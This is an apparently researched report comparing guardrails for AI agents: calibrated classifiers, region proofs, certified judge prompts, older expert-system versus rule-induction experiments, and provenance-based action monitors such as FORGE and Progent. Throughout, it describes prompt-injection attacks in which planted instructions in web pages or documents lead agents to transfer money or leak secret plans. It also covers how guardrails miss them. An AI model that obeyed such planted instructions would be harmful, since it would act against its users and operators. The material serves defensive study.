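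Blocking also changes what the agent tries next, which tests on a fixed list of cases can't show. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks containing planted instructions. A gate using a small judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a repeat with 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5, a blocked call had led the agent to take different actions.

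### Why Llama Guard did worse on agents

Ray also measured Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta that companies use in production. On a hand-assembled set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a public test of whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, it flagged 54% of the planted instructions and 10% of the users' genuine requests. Its miss rate was therefore much higher on AgentDojo (46%, compared with 15%), while its false-block rate was nearly the same.

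Ray attributes the drop to Llama Guard's categories of harmful content, which only partly match the ways an agent can break its operator's policy. An instruction to transfer money contains nothing offensive, but it is a violation if it came from a web page instead of the user. The AgentDojo test gave the classifier only the instruction, without its source, so the drop may reflect missing information as well as the wrong categories. The sample is also small, since 54% is 19 of 35 instructions.

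Another of Ray's experiments used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted data in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. When also told the source, a model with seven billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs, but one with half a billion gave both versions the same score every time.

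For half its blocks to be right, the shop needs a classifier that is 199 times as likely to flag a violation as a permitted case. Llama Guard was about 9 times as likely on the hand-assembled set and about 5 times as likely on AgentDojo.

### Proving that a classifier flags a whole region

Calibration gives a rate, but Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, wanted a proof that a classifier flags every member of a class of harmful inputs. Text has no obvious equivalent of "all points within this distance", and solvers such as Reluplex can't handle large language models. They therefore worked with the classifier's internal representations instead of the text itself.

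A classifier of this type first turns a text into a list of d numbers, its representation x. A final layer then computes the score

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the results. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a cut-off τ. The proof has four steps:

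1. Run 10,000 texts already labelled harmful through the classifier and record their representations.
2. Rotate the axes to follow the directions in which these points spread, so that a box fits them more tightly. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged.
3. Find the lowest value l and the highest value u on each axis. These are the sides of the box.
4. Compute the score at the worst corner, taking l wherever the weight is positive and u wherever it is negative.

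Each term of the sum is as small as it can be at that corner, so no point in the box scores lower. If the corner scores above τ, the classifier flags the entire box. Otherwise, the corner is a counterexample. Suppose there are two axes with weights 2 and −1, b is zero, and the box runs from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 0 to 1 on the second. The lowest-scoring corner is (1, 1), where the sum is 1 and the score is about 0.73. The classifier flags the whole box if τ is 0.5, but misses that corner if τ is 0.8.

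Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers for toxic text, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed at both cut-offs tried, because every arrangement of boxes, whether one large box or several smaller ones, contained points that the classifier treats as safe. Yet in an ordinary test, the Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful texts and wrongly flagged only three of 100 benign ones.

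This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it sounds. The worst corner combines the extremes of every axis, and there may be no text whose representation lies there. The researchers can't turn a corner back into words to check. They found real failures among the texts used to build the boxes, with scores as low as 0.003 from the Llama classifier against a cut-off of 0.80. But a box drawn around all 10,000 points must fail if one of those points scores too low, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the low scores. The researchers would have learned more from a pass, because it would have covered points that nobody had tested.

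#### Where the boxes come from

A pass would also have been useful only if the box contained most harmful texts and few benign ones. The researchers built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and tested them on 100 other harmful texts and 100 benign ones. The single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the new harmful texts, so a proof about it would not have covered most of them. The box for GPT-2 contained 83%, but it also contained many benign texts, so proving that the classifier flags everything in the box would have proved that it wrongly blocks those texts.

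The boxes are a specification learned from examples, like the formulas a program can mine from records of past events. They inherit any gaps and wrong labels in the examples. They also depend on the classifier under test, which supplies the representations, so retraining it means drawing new boxes. An operator could run a box as a guardrail, as the verification paradox suggests, but the Llama box would miss 77% of new harmful texts, while the classifier it was meant to check missed none of the 100. The proof covers only the final layer, so it doesn't guarantee that a newly worded threat will get a representation near those of earlier threats.

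Kezins and colleagues also tried a less strict version, which replaces the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions and calculates how much of each distribution the classifier flags. At the cut-offs that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. In the ordinary test, the same classifiers had caught 85%, 100% and 86% of harmful texts. The calculated figures describe the fitted distributions and are a poor guide to the classifiers' performance on text. BERT reached 100% with a lower cut-off, but then it also flagged 59 of the 100 benign texts.

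### The guarantee each guardrail can carry

Better engineering will not necessarily produce a perfect filter for the pressure clause. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a language model can produce every possible text, a filter without errors exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. For some policies no such algorithm exists. For example, no filter can always tell from a program's text whether running it will lead to a harmful action. A monitor that sees every action and can stop it, however, will block that harmful action without error. This is a strong reason to check an agent's tool calls instead of predicting them from its text.

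The theorem doesn't show that the pressure clause is one of these policies. Its result about the effects of messages assumes a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, which no customer does. If messages are limited in length, a perfect filter is possible in principle, though we may not know how to build one. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. The shop lacks an agreed set of forbidden messages. Amer and colleagues recommend writing requirements about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and adversary.

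A policy-reading model can meet such a requirement. Many commercial models return only "allow" or "block", with no score to calibrate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these models. It generates alternative wordings of the model's instructions, tests them on labelled attacks and calculates an upper limit for each wording's true miss rate, corrected for having tried several. Among the wordings whose limit is below the target, it chooses the one that blocks the fewest permitted cases.

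With a target miss rate of at most 10% at 90% confidence, the adaptive search found a prompt for GPT-5.4-mini that missed 1% of planted instructions on one test set and let through 78% of harmless content. When the target was relaxed to 30%, the prompt it found missed 18% and let through 89% of harmless content. Every certified prompt stayed within its target on fresh test data. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

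| Guardrail | Possible guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule on actions | No forbidden action passes and no permitted action is stopped | The rule matches the policy, its facts are accurate, and every action goes through it |
| Trained classifier with a calibrated cut-off | The miss rate is below a chosen level on average | Future violations resemble the labelled ones |
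| Trained classifier with a proof about a region | The final layer flags every representation in the region | The region matches what the operator wants to block |
| Policy-reading model with certified instructions | The miss rate is below a chosen level with stated confidence | Future cases resemble the labelled ones, and the model and instructions stay the same |

These guarantees also take different amounts of work to renew after a change. An edited refund rule is exact again immediately, but a rewritten pressure clause needs new evidence. To show with 90% confidence that one fixed set of instructions misses fewer than 1% of violations, the shop would have to test it on at least 230 violations, and it would have to catch them all. If 0.5% of messages are violations, staff would have to read about 46,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many.

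## Experiments that set experts' rules against rules learned from cases

The staff who read those messages could label them, or they could explain how they recognise pressure and a programmer could code the explanation. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers compared these two ways of using an expert's knowledge, because the AI industry then relied on the second and found it slow.

An expert system is a program that stores specialist knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and applies it to a user's case. To build one, a programmer known as a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. Some ran for years, including XCON, which configured computer orders, and a system that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. But expert systems never dominated business computing. *Knowledge Acquisition*, an account of Tom Gruber's research in the 1980s,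 gives the main reason as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into explicit rules. Interviews could take months, and many specialists couldn't explain decisions they made correctly every day.

Rule induction was a way to get rules without interviewing experts. An expert supplies cases they have already decided, and a program derives if-then rules from them.

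### Diagnosing soybeans in Illinois

The best-known comparison comes from the University of Illinois. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes an experimental expert system covering 17 diseases. A grower answered questions about up to 41 features of the plants and their surroundings, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves, and the system suggested a diagnosis.

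The system had two sets of rules. The researchers wrote one set by turning plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose each disease into formulas. A program derived the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

The pathologists distinguished significant signs of a disease from signs that merely help to confirm it. The researchers gave the two groups weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so that

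score = 0.8 × (average match on significant signs) + 0.2 × (average match on confirming signs)

One example is a field in August with normal rainfall and temperature. The leaves are abnormal, with mildew on their upper surface and spots without yellow halos, and some have fallen early. The stems are normal, and the whole field is affected.

The rule for powdery mildew has three significant signs: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on the upper leaf surface. All three match, so their average is 1. The two confirming signs are a temperature that is at least normal and rainfall that is below normal. Only the temperature matches, so their average is 0.5. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

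Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, so this field fails one of that rule's significant signs. Michalski and colleagues put the average for those signs at 0.86. One of the two confirming signs matches, which gives 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. (The figure of 0.86 is six matches out of seven, but the printed rule has eight significant conditions. Counting all eight gives a score of 0.80 and doesn't change the diagnosis.)

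The system reports the disease with the highest score and any other disease that scores within 0.2 of it and above a threshold of 0.65. Here it reports powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, downy mildew would score 0.9, and powdery mildew would fall just below the threshold and not be reported.

Michalski and colleagues ran both sets of rules on 340 cases:

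| | Pathologists' stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules rarely left out the right disease, but in about a quarter of cases they listed it below a wrong one. The pathologists had evidently named relevant signs, but the formulas built from their descriptions were poor at separating diseases that look alike. The first row is more relevant to the shop because a guardrail has to give one verdict or pass the case to a person, while a grower can look into three suggestions.

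The induced rules have a weakness that the table doesn't show. The rule for purple seed stain has two alternative sets of conditions, and the second requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no mention of purple. Presumably those conditions were enough to distinguish the disease from the others in the training cases. If a new disease turned the seeds green but left their size and the leaves normal, the rule would classify it as purple seed stain. No pathologist would write such a rule, and one who read it would probably object. A classifier trained on the pressure clause can rely on the same kind of shortcut.

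### How much the soybean figures can bear

A score of 97.6% would mean little if the program had derived its rules from the same 340 cases. The 1983 report doesn't say how the researchers separated training cases from test cases, but the cases appear to come from an earlier experiment that Michalski published with Richard Chilausky in 1980. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham later reanalysed the data. According to her letters and notes, passed on to the data archive in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992), the 1980 paper used 290 cases for training and a different file of 340 for testing, and the cases covered 15 diseases, not 17.

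According to the archive's notes, *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the program learned nine of the 15 diseases from only ten training cases each. A different learning method, trained on 290 cases and tested on 340, scored 97.1%, so the high score was not peculiar to one program. But the notes also cite a paper on why this data set is so easy to predict, which is a reason not to expect 97% on other data.

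The researchers tried several formulas for combining conditions, and chose the formula and threshold for each set of rules by experiment. They don't say which cases they used for this. If they used the test cases, both scores are somewhat too high, despite the separate files. The researchers also assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the figure of 71.8% depends on their arithmetic as well as on the pathologists' descriptions.

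Edwards found problems in the archived data. In 144 test cases, the record listed the stem as normal but also listed the plant as fallen over, which counts as a stem abnormality. In 39, it listed stem cankers as absent but gave their colour. When she applied some of the pathologists' rules by hand, she couldn't reproduce the published results, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot.

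She then obtained a second file from Michalski's group and concluded that somebody had probably swapped "yes" and "no" for fallen plants in the archive. Correcting this and the other contradictions made little difference, as the right disease was among those suggested in an average of 82.9% of cases before the corrections and 83.0% after. The swapped codes therefore neither undermine the comparison nor explain why she couldn't reproduce it. Her figures aren't directly comparable with the published 96.9%, because she averaged over diseases and scored the rules in her own way.

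The rainfall conditions in two of the pathologists' rules were also in doubt. The published rule for rhizoctonia root rot called for below-normal rainfall, but all ten archived cases of the disease had above-normal rainfall, so Edwards reversed the condition. It is unclear whether the mistake was in the system or only in the printed paper. If it was in the system, a reversed inequality sign caused part of the pathologists' poor score. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule and the induced rule contradicted each other about rainfall, and so did the two data files. Edwards could not tell which was right. Labelled cases can expose a mistake in a written rule only if the records are correct.

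#### What pathologists say and what they do

The correct answer for each case was a pathologist's diagnosis. The experiment therefore showed that rules learned from cases matched pathologists' diagnoses better than rules researchers coded from what pathologists said about diagnosis. It didn't show that the learned rules were better at identifying diseases. If the pathologists regularly mistook one disease for another, the program would have learned the same mistake and the test would have counted it as correct.

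Learned rules can beat the experts when the labels come from later events. Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, describe a project at American Express UK, where loan officers decided on borderline applicants. The officers were right no more than half the time about who would fail to repay. A decision tree, a flow chart of tests that a program derives from examples, predicted correctly for 70% of these applicants. The program learned from 1,014 past cases with 18 facts about each applicant, and it used about ten of those facts. The company put the tree into use after less than a week's work.

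The shop has few outcomes of this kind for the pressure clause. A complaint or a cancelled order might mean a message pressured someone, but many customers who feel pressured never complain. Staff verdicts are therefore likely to be both the training data and the standard, as they were in Illinois.

The program that learned the soybean rules also started with knowledge taken from experts, as Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy*. In their view, the experiment compared learning plus interviews with interviews alone.

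### Students grading lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel wanted a comparison in which the learning program was given only cases. They asked business students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to give 100 imaginary lecturers a final grade from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned each lecturer four random scores on the same scale, for teaching the important concepts, teaching method, ability to interest students and attitude towards them. The students then wrote rules explaining how they had graded, typically of the form "if these scores, then this grade".

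Of the 60 students who heard the instructions, 39 graded the lecturers, and only 14 also finished a set of rules they were satisfied with. Most graded all the lecturers in less than 20 minutes but needed over an hour to write the rules, about 13 per student.

For each of the 14, the researchers trained models on 70% of the grades and tried to predict the remaining 30%. They then compared the predictions with those of the student's own rules. The measure was the mean square error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades, so lower is better:

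| Method | Mean square error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.319 |
| Regression, a weighted sum of the four scores | 0.533 |
| OLM, a learner that never gives a better lecturer a lower grade | 0.551 |
| The student's own rules | 1.269 |

These published averages are all slightly too low, because each is a total for 14 students divided by 15. Dividing by 14 gives 0.342 for the neural network and 1.361 for the rules, and the ranking stays the same.

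The neural network beat the student's own rules for all 14 students. Regression did so for 13, and its average error is as high as it is mainly because of one very large error for the other student. The students' rules did worse than predicting the average grade for every lecturer, which would have given a mean square error of about 0.98, since the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99. The rules were also less consistent than the grades. Ben-David and Mandel found that the lecturer with equal or better scores got the lower grade in 1.9% of comparisons among the grades and 4.4% among the rules.

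Ben-David and Mandel urge caution about their results. Their subjects were students grading fictitious lecturers, on a problem with four features that may have required no expertise, and this may have favoured the learning programs. The most serious limitation is that they treated each student's first set of rules as final. A knowledge engineer would normally run the rules on some cases, show the expert the mistakes and revise. A student who saw that a rule gave good lecturers a 1 could have fixed it in minutes. The experiment therefore measures how well people explain themselves at the first attempt, without help, and is weaker evidence of what a team could achieve with a month of testing.

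A project in Italy tested learned rules against a stronger set of hand-written ones. Langley and Simon report that engineers at Enichem, a chemical company, already had an expert system for diagnosing faults in motor pumps, built from interviews with a specialist. Researchers then had the specialist label 209 sets of pump measurements and used a learning program to derive new rules from them. The new rules were more accurate and replaced the old ones, and they later helped the specialist's less experienced successor. Here too, the program used the specialist's account of what causes each fault, which limited the rules it could choose.

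### Whether induction only moves the bottleneck

In 1987, *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published a dispute about what such results prove. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield examined Expert-Ease, a commercial program that derived decision trees from up to about 300 examples. Bloomfield asked why experts who can't explain their decisions should be any better at choosing a set of examples that covers everything they know.

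Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was "a regular empirical finding". They cited a 1976 soybean study in which an expert's hand-written rules diagnosed 83% of test cases correctly, while rules induced from examples the expert supplied diagnosed over 99%. They also referred to successful projects in industry and medicine. They disclosed in the reply that Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease. The figures show that an expert could supply good examples for one well-studied crop. However, Chilausky and Michalski, who ran the 1980 experiment, also worked on the 1976 study, so the two results are not independent.

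Ben-David and Mandel's design avoids Bloomfield's question because their students only judged the lecturers and didn't choose them. The shop could do the same by drawing messages at random from its records, but violations of the pressure clause are so rare that a random sample would contain few of them. To find more, somebody has to decide where to look, perhaps among complaints or messages that mention deadlines, and kinds of pressure that nobody thought of will be missing from the examples. Langley and Simon describe a printing plant where the missing examples were of presses working well. Technicians recorded the settings when a press went wrong but saw no point in recording them otherwise, and it took considerable effort to persuade them to do so.

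Bloomfield also asked where the attributes, the facts that describe each example, come from. An irrelevant attribute can look perfect by accident. If every patient in a small set of records has a different age, a program can sort them all correctly by age alone. A missing attribute does as much damage. Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line Y = X. The program never found the rule "X equals Y". It divided the graph into rectangles that happened to sort the ten points, and would have classified any new point by its rectangle.

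Bratko and Michie answered that the program would have found the rule if somebody had supplied the attribute "X equals Y", and that a hand-written rule can't go beyond its vocabulary either. The limit does apply to both methods, but a person who understands the problem can usually see that a comparison is missing and add it. The shop's refund clause contains such a comparison, since an approval counts only if it is for the same order as the refund. A programmer would write that the two order numbers must match, while a program like Expert-Ease that received them as separate attributes would learn ranges of order numbers.

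Bratko and Michie also claimed that induction tools help experts notice missing attributes. Experience at a Slovenian steel mill, another of Langley and Simon's cases, supports both sides. The mill wanted to capture a chemist's judgement about the emulsion that cools its rollers. Interviews failed, but a decision tree induced from the chemist's decisions worked well enough to be used. The tree stopped working satisfactorily after the mill changed the emulsion and its supplier, and attempts to adapt the tree by hand failed. New examples of the chemist's decisions helped only after the developers and the chemist had worked out a new set of attributes.

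Langley and Simon conclude from such projects that much of the power of applied machine learning comes from formulating the problem and choosing the attributes, and less from the learning method. Their survey concentrates on successes, so it can't show how often induction fails. Still, it supports a middle position in the dispute, because induction reduced the interviewing but people still had to decide what to record about each case.

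Bloomfield ended with conditions for using induction. Experts should be confident that the examples include the important ones, attributes and their values should be clearly defined, and there should be instructions for cases that fit none of the known patterns. Developers should also work out the consequences of wrong classifications before they start. The second condition is especially hard to meet for the pressure clause, because "distressed" needs a clear definition.

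### Letting experts correct a program with cases

Geoffrey Webb and Jason Wells of Deakin University in Australia tried to combine experts' rules with rules learned from cases. In *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition* (1995), they describe a program called The Knowledge Factory, in which an expert and a learning algorithm work on the same set of rules and communicate mainly through examples. For each rule, the program shows the expert which cases it classifies correctly, which it gets wrong and which it fails to cover. The expert can edit the rule, or give a case that it should include or exclude. To include a case, the program widens the rule as little as possible. To exclude a case, it lists the smallest changes that would work, and the expert picks one.

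Webb and Wells expect this to work because experts often find it hard to say how a rule should change but easy to point to a case it gets wrong. The expert is also needed because several rules often fit the examples equally well. Suppose that every message the shop's staff labelled as pressure mentioned a deadline and went to a bereaved customer, and that no permitted message did either. A program could learn to block every message that mentions a deadline, every message to a bereaved customer, or only messages that meet both conditions. All three rules sort the examples perfectly. The first would stop ordinary sales reminders and the second would stop condolences, which the staff know but their labels don't show. The Knowledge Factory can list such alternatives and let the expert choose. Webb and Wells present a working prototype and the reasoning behind it, but report no accuracy figures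 from experts who used it.

### What carries over to a guardrail

The experiments support collecting verdicts before writing rules when staff can apply a clause but not explain it. In both direct comparisons, people's decisions were a better source of rules than their descriptions of how they decide, and the students needed far less time to make the decisions than to describe them. The shop can state the refund clause in full, so it doesn't need to collect verdicts for that clause.

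The advantage depends on giving the classifier the facts the experts used. If staff judge a message after reading the customer's earlier email about a death in the family, and the classifier sees only the message, more labels won't make up for the missing email. Ray's judges likewise could not tell identical tool calls apart without knowing who had given the instruction. Modern text classifiers remove one of Bloomfield's difficulties because they work from the words themselves, so nobody has to list attributes in advance. But they don't give the shop a readable rule, like the one in which a pathologist could notice that purple was missing.

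Labels also have to be consistent. Ben-David and Mandel trained a separate model for each student, so students who cared mostly about teaching method didn't have to agree with those who cared about attitude. But a shop needs a single guardrail. If its staff disagree about what counts as pressure, a model trained on all their labels will learn a mixture that may match nobody's judgement.

The shop can now use a policy-reading model, an option the old experiments didn't test. The Illinois researchers had to turn the pathologists' descriptions into weights, thresholds and averages before a computer could use them, and that translation may have caused some of the 26-point gap. A policy-reading model could use the descriptions as the pathologists gave them. It would still lack whatever they failed to mention, but nobody would have to decide that significant signs count for exactly 0.8.

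## Tests of hand-written rules and language models on the actions of AI agents

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) compared hand-written rules with language models as guardrails on the actions of AI agents, such as shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), database queries and software installations. The guardrail had to allow each action, allow it with a warning, send it to a person for review, or block it.

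*AgentTrust* (May 2026) describes the first version of the system, which used 170 hand-written rules and scored 95.0% on its own 300 test scenarios. In June, Yang, an independent researcher working alone, tested whether rules like these would work on actions from other sources, and whether a language model acting as judge would do better.

### Fixed tokens and look-alikes

Yang sorts dangerous actions by how they can be detected. Some contain a fixed token, a piece of text that harmless actions almost never contain, such as a command to delete the whole file system or a private key pasted into a program. A word pattern can catch these. Other dangerous actions look like harmless ones. A thief might steal customers' details with the same query that an analyst runs for a monthly report, so any pattern that matches the theft also matches the report.

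The main test used 189 actions in eight categories, collected independently of the rules. A second person relabelled them without seeing the original labels, and agreement between the two sets (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published percentages imply that 58 of the actions were harmless and 87 dangerous, with the rest in between.

| Guardrail | Exact verdict correct | Harmless actions not simply allowed | Dangerous actions allowed or only warned about |
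|---|---|---|---|
| 170 rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules plus an extra pack | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

Yang writes that four judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%, but only three did. Yang also concludes that a more capable judge raises fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. The table doesn't support this for the Claude models, since Haiku raised no false alarms but missed five times as many dangerous actions as Sonnet.

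Yang wrote the extra pack to answer the objection that the rules failed only because there were too few. Yang studied separate development examples, wrote more rules for cloud services and build systems, and then tested them on the 189 actions. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, and the rules missed far fewer dangerous actions without raising more false alarms. Accuracy stayed the same in three look-alike categories, at 29% for databases, 59% for monitoring and 50% for software packages. Opus scored 86%, 78% and 80% on the same categories.

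The pack improved two of the five categories that Yang's table labels as look-alike, network traffic from 52% to 65% and build systems from 36% to 48%. The result shows that useful rules for the other three were hard to write, but it doesn't prove Yang's claim that rules can't work on look-alike categories. The categories average only 24 actions each, and one person wrote all the rules.

### Adding a judge to rules that already work

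The rules did much better on a more familiar set of 630 actions, classifying 95.4% of them correctly. The best judge alone got 91.0% right, and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions. Yang had patched the rules since first releasing this set, so it was not an entirely fresh test.

The best results on this set came from combining the rules with the judge. The rules give a verdict first, and the judge can then make it stricter but never more lenient, and only if its stated confidence is above a threshold. With Sonnet as the judge, accuracy rose to 98.3% and the miss rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9% (from 21 of the 344 dangerous actions to 3). The false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%.

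The threshold matters a lot. In one mode of the May version, a judge reviewed every action the rules didn't block, and the stricter verdict always applied. On the original 300 scenarios, this raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% and cut accuracy to 88.0%. Yang set the new thresholds by hand for each provider's models and reports the best setting for each data set, so a company that had to choose its threshold in advance might do slightly worse.

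On the 189 unfamiliar actions, the same combination scored about 78%, below the 85% of the best judge alone, because the judge could not cancel the rules' false alarms. Yang therefore relies mainly on the judge when the traffic is unfamiliar. A shop would have to label a sample of its own agent's actions to find out which arrangement suits it.

### Turning verdicts into rules and precedents

Calling a judge takes time and money, so Yang designed the system to learn from each verdict. If the judge finds a dangerous fixed token that no rule covers, the system writes a new rule so that it can decide without the judge next time. A look-alike action has no such token, so the system stores the case as a precedent.

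The simplest way to use a precedent is to find the most similar stored action and reuse its verdict. On 98 look-alike actions, this was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. Accepting only very close matches didn't help, since no similarity cut-off reached 95% accuracy. The closest match to a harmful action is often its harmless look-alike, which has the opposite verdict.

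Yang then gave the precedents to the judge as reading material and let it decide each case afresh:

| Precedents supplied | Accuracy on look-alikes |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The judge's own past verdicts | 72% |
| Past verdicts on which two judges agreed | 84% |
| Past cases with the correct labels | 79% |

Without a filter, only 70% of the stored verdicts were correct, and the judge repeated some of its old mistakes. Requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct verdicts to 97%, but it took a second model call and discarded 38% of the cases. Oddly, this memory beat one with entirely correct labels, which Yang had treated as the upper limit. The gap is about five actions out of 98, so it may be due to chance. Alternatively, cases on which two judges agree may make clearer precedents.

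In a simulation of 30 streams of 1,500 actions, the share of actions sent to the judge fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the look-alikes rose from 71% to 80%. Overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%. The system never blocked a harmless action outright, though it sometimes warned about one or sent one for review. This is only an observation, because software can't know in advance which actions are harmless, though Yang calls it a guarantee. The 45,000 simulated actions are not separate tests, because the simulation replayed verdicts that Yang had already measured on a small collection. Yang acknowledges that live traffic would have a different mix of actions and attackers who adapt, and that the judge's errors could carry over into both the new rules and the stored precedents.

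### Whether rules fail "by construction"

No function of the text can give different verdicts to two actions that are identical character for character. Yang's strongest claim is that rules therefore can't separate look-alikes "by construction". The same limit applies to a language model that sees only the text, as it did to Ray's judges on identical tool calls.

If Opus classifies 86% of the database actions correctly, its input must contain information that distinguishes most of the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Yang's action format includes fields for the destination and the target resource, and several of Yang's example pairs differ in where the data goes. A program can read those fields too. The experiment shows that one set of patterns used the available information poorly, and that a language model used it well without anyone listing the relevant signs beforehand.

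The shop's refund clause is a look-alike case, because a $700 refund looks the same whether or not a manager approved it. One line of code still decides it correctly by reading the approval record. A rule can often separate look-alikes if it has access to the fact that distinguishes them, such as a permission, a destination or the origin of the data.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give an example of a permission. A user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who may be the user's son or a new colleague with the same name. Their rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce:

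```
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent has to ask the user before paying anyone outside the family. The name "Bob" doesn't show whether the payee is a relative, but a list of verified relatives does, if somebody keeps it up to date. In tests on agents that run code, rules of this kind stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

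Origin and destination can distinguish the report from the theft. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE that records which messages and files may have influenced each action. One of its rules is

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule blocks an action that sends something to an outsider, was influenced by untrusted material, and carries sensitive data. An agent with only a written instruction not to leak data leaked top-secret plans in all five trials after reading a document with planted instructions. With the rule in force, the agent never leaked them, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

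Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply the same idea to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. They point out that a fixed list of permitted websites is either insecure or too strict, because fetching a page is normally harmless unless the address itself contains confidential data. Their system runs each command in an enclosure, records what it opens, and holds back its file changes and network requests until they pass a check. Every source has a label that states whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a command combines two sources, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

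{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The agent may then send the result to Ben. It may send the result to Ana only if the user approves or if everything that could have influenced the agent was trusted. A rule of this kind can therefore allow a query when the finance team receives the answer, and block the same query when an untrusted web page may have caused the agent to send the answer to a stranger. Neither such a rule nor a language model that sees only the query can detect an employee who is entitled to the data and means to misuse it.

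### What structured policies cost

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write the rules for each task. If the user asks for a summary of unread emails, the model might permit the tool that reads email but not the one that sends it. A program then checks every call against these rules. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more, and a logic solver compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

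A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval, as 6% did in the tests on AgentDojo, the public test of planted instructions.

Both Progent and FORGE have results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Policy | Successful attacks, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Progent: rules on tools and arguments, written for each task | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
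| FORGE: rules on who requested an action and where its details came from | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE with a stricter policy: no consequential action after reading untrusted content | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |

The two systems have different starting points, partly because the FORGE agent already had a simple defence that repeated the user's request, so the table can't be used to rank them. But the two FORGE policies ran under the same conditions, and the stricter one reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half compared with the other while improving security only very slightly.

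CaMeL, an earlier design, keeps the agent's planning separate from the data it retrieves and tracks where each value came from to check tool calls against a policy. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences and lost comparatively little usefulness. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes several successors, including Prudentia, which separates permission to trust a piece of data from approval to act on it.

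Origin rules make agents fail so many tasks because legitimate instructions also arrive through untrusted channels. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, while another email contains planted instructions. A rule that treats all email alike either blocks both or allows both, so somebody has to specify that Alice's list should be followed. Progent treats the extra permissions the list requires as an expansion and asks for approval. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every such request automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the requests, no attacks succeeded.

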